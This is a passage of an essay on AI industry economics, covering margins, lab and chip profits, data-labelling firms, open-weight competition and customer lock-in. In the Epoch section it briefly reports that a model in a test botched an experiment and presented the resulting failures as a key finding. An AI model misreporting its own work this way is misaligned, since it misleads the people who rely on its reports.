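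The newsletter essay *Do Gross Margins Matter Anymore?* argues for tolerating lower gross margins because AI may reduce the number of people a company needs, so its operating margin could improve even as its gross margin falls. Lorica reported that Anthropic was earning over $6.6 million a year for each person it employed, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. But rivals can use the same tools to reduce their staff, and if a company has replaced salaries with computing bills, its costs may rise faster as its sales grow.

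### How a16z revised its argument

In August 2023, Martin Casado and Sarah Wang of a16z argued that the problems described in 2020 had been real but that generative AI largely escaped them. They illustrated those problems with a cherry-picking robot that might cost $20 million to build at 80% accuracy, $200 million at 90% and $1 billion at 95%. They argued that generative products would avoid these rising costs because many had no strict standard of correctness. In other uses, such as writing code, the user would check the output, so the seller would not have to employ people to do it.

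They also compared the cost of creating an image. A model used about a tenth of a cent of computing, while a designer would charge at least $100, or 100,000 times as much. The comparison shows how much a buyer could save, but it is weak evidence about the seller's margin, because rivals with equally cheap models would push the price down. When users check the output, the customer bears that labour cost instead of the seller. This improves the seller's gross margin, but the customer gets less value from the product and may pay less for it.

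The prediction about labs was partly right. Casado and Wang wrote that at a few companies that trained their own models, revenue growth had already outpaced the cost of training and running them. Anthropic came close to that description in 2026. OpenAI spent nearly one and a half times its revenue on research in 2025, although its operating loss fell from about 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160%.

The later essay, *Questioning Margins is a Boring Cliche*, dates from about late August 2025, since it mentions the recent launch of GPT-5 and the release of DeepSeek V3.1 during drafting. By then critics had turned to application companies, and a16z replied that these companies' low margins were temporary. It argued that they could limit their heaviest users, send easy queries to cheap models and sell more profitable plans to businesses. It added that the labs were competing too hard to exploit application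 companies, and that the cost of running a model of a given quality had fallen by a factor of 10 to more than 100 in 18 months.

Much of this is sound. The subscription example above shows how much a limit on 5% of users can achieve, and Anthropic's price cuts a year later fit the claim about competition. The argument is weakest in linking cheaper models to better margins, and the essay itself called it "too simplistic" to connect the two directly. Customers move to newer models and longer tasks, which uses up some of the saving, and competition can force application companies to pass the rest on to buyers. The essay also gave no margin for any company. It said many leading applications kept growing strongly after introducing usage limits, which is the right test of whether customers valued the product or only the subsidy, but it named none of them and gave no figures.

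a16z had a financial interest in the answer. It had invested in Anysphere, among other AI companies, and higher valuations for such companies benefit investors who already own shares. Even so, the essay accepted that low margins would sometimes be fatal, and that companies with persistently low margins "should be valued accordingly".

### Who has made the profit

Nvidia, which sells the chips, has made the clearest profits. On November 17, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for its latest quarter, with about 93% of the revenue coming from data centres (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). Its profit after all costs, including research and tax, was 56% of revenue and nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for the quarter to September. In 2020, Determined AI had predicted that competition would end Nvidia's monopoly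 pricing within five to seven years, but more than six years later Nvidia's accounts showed little sign of this.

Cloud providers have also done well, though their earnings from AI are harder to isolate. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's entire revenue for the year, but Microsoft had to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37%, but most of its business was ordinary computing and storage. The cloud companies' AI sales also depend partly on money they have invested in their customers. Google, for example, is an investor in Anthropic, which will pay it at least $121 billion under a hosting agreement.

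The timing of these profits may exaggerate the contrast. Nvidia records its profit when it sells a chip, while the cloud company that buys it spreads the cost over several years and hopes to rent the chip out for long enough to recover the money. If demand holds up, some of the profit will reach the cloud companies and labs later. If it doesn't, they will be left with the equipment and leases, while Nvidia will lose future orders but keep what it has already earned.

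## What markets have shown about human labour and competition since 2020

The essay's second concern about costs was that AI companies would keep paying people to label data, handle edge cases and adapt products to each customer. People still do all of this work, but AI labs, specialist suppliers and customers now pay for much of it, so less of the cost appears in startups' accounts.

### Experts who train the models

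A company that builds on a foundation model can skip most of the data gathering that startups paid for in 2020, because the lab that built the model has already done it. The labs buy much of this work from firms that recruit lawyers, doctors and researchers to write examples and grade models' answers.

Mercor, one of the largest of these firms, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $10 million or less a year before, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for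 data labelers* put annual revenue at $1.5 billion for Scale AI and $1.2 billion for Surge.

These firms have the economics of a services business. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Customers also leave easily. OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, and Meta paused its contract with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026. Sacra credited both events with speeding up Handshake's growth.

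Investors paid high prices anyway. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026). The valuation was about ten times Mercor's annualised revenue in June, or 30 times what it kept after paying contractors.

The labs' bill is fairly small relative to their revenue. Mercor's annualised revenue of $2 billion and the other three firms' figures add up to about $5.7 billion a year, although the estimates have different dates. Even if Anthropic had bought everything the four firms sold in the third quarter of 2026, it would have spent about 8% of its revenue on them, less than the 10-15% that some startups spent on data in 2020. The comparison leaves out smaller suppliers and the labs' own staff. An application company pays its share of the cost through the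 price of the model.

### Engineers who adapt the product

By 2026 the labs, like the startups, were paying for forward-deployed engineers to fit their products to each customer's systems and procedures. Schmidt (2026) reported in the a16z essay *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road* that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced large joint ventures to configure their models for businesses. Schmidt reasoned that the labs would not spend billions on this work if they expected the next model to make it unnecessary. That is plausible, but a lab might also want its engineers on site because customers are less likely to leave once they have rebuilt their procedures around a product.

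Schmidt's essay includes advice from the heads of two AI application companies, who describe problems similar to the edge-case problem of 2020. Aman Gour of FurtherAI, which sells to insurers, said that two insurers can follow the same steps from application to policy but differ in which risks they escalate, which rule wins when two conflict, and when a person has to sign off. Many of these rules are unwritten. Prabhav Jain of 11x, which sells AI sales agents, said that its engineers tune the product for each customer. When 11x's agents phoned small businesses for one large client, few calls succeeded until the company learned how to hold people's attention for the first ten seconds.

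The effect on margins depends on how long the engineers stay. Suppose a startup sells a contract for $500,000 a year and spends $150,000 of that on computing and support, for a gross margin of 70%. If an engineer who costs $300,000 a year spends six months on the installation, the margin falls to 40% in the first year and returns to 70% in the second. If the customer's procedures keep changing and the engineer has to spend half of every year there, the margin stays at 40%.

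The startup bears this cost when the contract includes the engineer's time, but the customer pays if the startup bills for that time separately or if the customer hires a consultancy.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Casado and Bornstein mentioned remote operators for self-driving vehicles as an example of lasting human work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. The assistants do not drive the cars. They provide information when a car's software requests it, and the software can use or reject their advice.

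Waymo's cars were also providing more than 400,000 rides and driving more than four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. A taxi driver who averaged 20 miles an hour would need 30 minutes to cover the ten miles that Waymo's cars drive for each ride. At an invented rate of $30 an hour, remote assistance costs Waymo less than 90 cents per ride.

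Waymo bears this cost itself because it sells rides rather than software. The count leaves out cleaners, mechanics and other workers. Some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 moving cars.

Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request remote help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies that question in February, and none answered, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how busy the assistants are, so they can't tell how many more Waymo will need as it adds cars.

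### People who check the output

Many AI products leave the checking to the buyer. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested how much checking AI models would need if they did its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

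Some of the mistakes would have been easy to miss. While running an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had scored in October.

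A model that scores 82% may save the buyer much less than 82% of the labour. Suppose an analyst normally takes four hours to write a report. A model produces a draft in minutes, but the analyst needs an hour to check it and another 90 minutes to fix it. The buyer saves about an hour and a half and still pays for two and a half hours of the analyst's work.

The test covers only a handful of tasks from one research group, Epoch, whose standards may be higher than most buyers'. Some checking is also disappearing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that job.

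### Open-weight models and easy switching

The essay's claim about shallow moats now applies to the labs, whose models perform similarly, as well as to the application companies, which can all buy the same models. Open-weight models add to the pressure on both. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of the best open-weight model as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Three years earlier the open models were much weaker. On a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

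The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general index, while Mantell and Stewart reported six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers tune open models to the public tests. Raschka noted that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

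When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The table applies Kimi's price to the earlier coding task, in which an agent reads 1.2 million tokens and writes 40,000. The scores come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Score | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost of the task |
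|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | $2 / $10 | $2.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $4 / $20 | $5.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $10 / $50 | $14.00 |

The costs are approximate because different models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. An application company that charges $15 for the task would have a gross margin of 7% with Fable 5.1 and 81% with Kimi. But its rivals can switch to Kimi too, and if competition lowers the price to $5, the margin with Kimi falls to 44%.

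The labs' models are in danger of becoming a commodity. *Up the Stack*, an essay by Princeton scholars Narayanan and Kapur, bases this argument on the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two labs sell equally good models that cost $1 per task to run, and both charge $1.50. One lab can win nearly every customer by charging $1.49, the other responds with $1.48, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $1. Neither lab then earns anything towards the cost of training. Narayanan and Kapur think AI fits this theory unusually well because the leading models perform alike, the labs have similar costs, and routing software lets customers change suppliers easily.

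They supported the theory with the history of six industries that needed heavy investment. Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines mostly failed to keep the value they created. Cloud computing kept it through customer lock-in, and the chip manufacturer TSMC through a near-monopoly on the most advanced production. Six cases cannot settle the matter, and their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar disputes the cause. He blames regulation for the low profits of railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those industries are a poor guide to a lightly regulated one.

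One of their calculations is too pessimistic. They estimated that at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16-32 trillion in revenue a year to recover an investment of $4-8 trillion over five years. But net margin is normally calculated after gradually deducting the cost of equipment from revenue, so they counted much of the investment twice.

Labs can also avoid the price war as long as customers pay extra for the newest model. The newsletter Interconnects argued that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Anthropic's growth in 2026 supports this view. Narayanan and Kapur had already argued that such advantages are temporary and will shrink when large training runs stop producing much better models. They may be right, but they did not say when that would happen.

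### Labs that compete with their customers

Narayanan and Kapur expected the labs to sell finished products because these are harder for customers to swap than models. OpenAI already earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, and Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, was growing quickly. By selling these products, the labs compete with the application companies that buy from them.

A lab has a cost advantage in that contest. Suppose it charges an application company $10 for model use that costs the lab $5, and either company would spend another $3 turning the output into a finished product. The application company has to charge more than $13 to make a profit, while the lab could sell the same product for $10 and still make $2. The lab loses this advantage if the application company can get an equally good model elsewhere for $5, as Anysphere tried to do when it built its own coding model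 on an open-weight one. Open-weight models therefore protect application companies from the labs, but they also make it easier for new rivals to copy those companies.

Schmidt advised founders to avoid competing with the labs. In coding, writing and image generation, a better model directly makes a better product, so the labs' spending on training gives them an advantage. He thinks a startup that merely connects a good model to services such as Slack and Google Drive is probably "walking down the road to nowhere".

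Anysphere does not fit that advice well. Its tool Cursor competes directly with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, yet the company announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. George and Immerman allowed for such cases when they revisited their 2020 essay on moats, writing that momentum is not itself a moat but "earns you the right to build moats". Fast growth shows that customers want a product, but not that they will stay if a rival charges less. Handshake's revenue from AI training grew about a hundredfold in a year, although Sacra described that market as a commodity service.

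### Who could lock customers in

Writers at a16z have mostly looked for moats outside the model. In *Context is King*, Haber (2025) wrote that AI helps a product stand out but is "not a moat", and that a company protects itself by owning a customer's whole workflow, integrating with the customer's systems and earning its trust. Schmidt added that an application company can choose the best model for each step from any supplier, whereas a lab won't send work to its competitors. The application company can also take responsibility for complying with industry rules, such as those in insurance or law.

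Schmidt's most important argument is that a company that has handled a thousand insurance applications has seen exceptions that a new entrant hasn't, and learns more each time a customer's staff correct its output. This is more optimistic than a16z's own 2019 essay on data moats. Corrections made inside a customer's workflow may be harder for rivals to obtain than the chatbot questions in that essay, but their value could level off in the same way. Schmidt gave no measurements of how quickly that happens.

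Narayanan and Kapur agreed that lock-in comes from accumulated records, customised workflows and users' habits, but thought the labs could be the ones to benefit. An AI agent that works with every team in a company would pick up knowledge nobody had written down, and replacing it could be harder than replacing ordinary software. They called this the most speculative possibility. The labs' attempts to build marketplaces around their models had so far failed or created little lock-in.

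Haber and Schmidt both drew examples from a16z's own investments. Their evidence is mainly what founders have told them, which helps explain how the products work but is weak on whether customers stay. Narayanan and Kapur, on the other side, have no comparable financial interest, but they are committed to the view that AI will develop like earlier technologies, and they set aside the possibility that one lab pulls far ahead. None of these essays reports how many customers left after a price rise or after a lab launched a competing product, which would be the most direct test of lock-in.

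Established software companies may have a better claim than either the labs or the startups. Much of the data that would tie a customer to an AI product is already in systems run by companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where the labs mostly can't reach it. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, so the extra cost to the buyer appears to be zero. Large customers can resist lock-in by demanding, before they sign, the right to move their data and workflows to another supplier.
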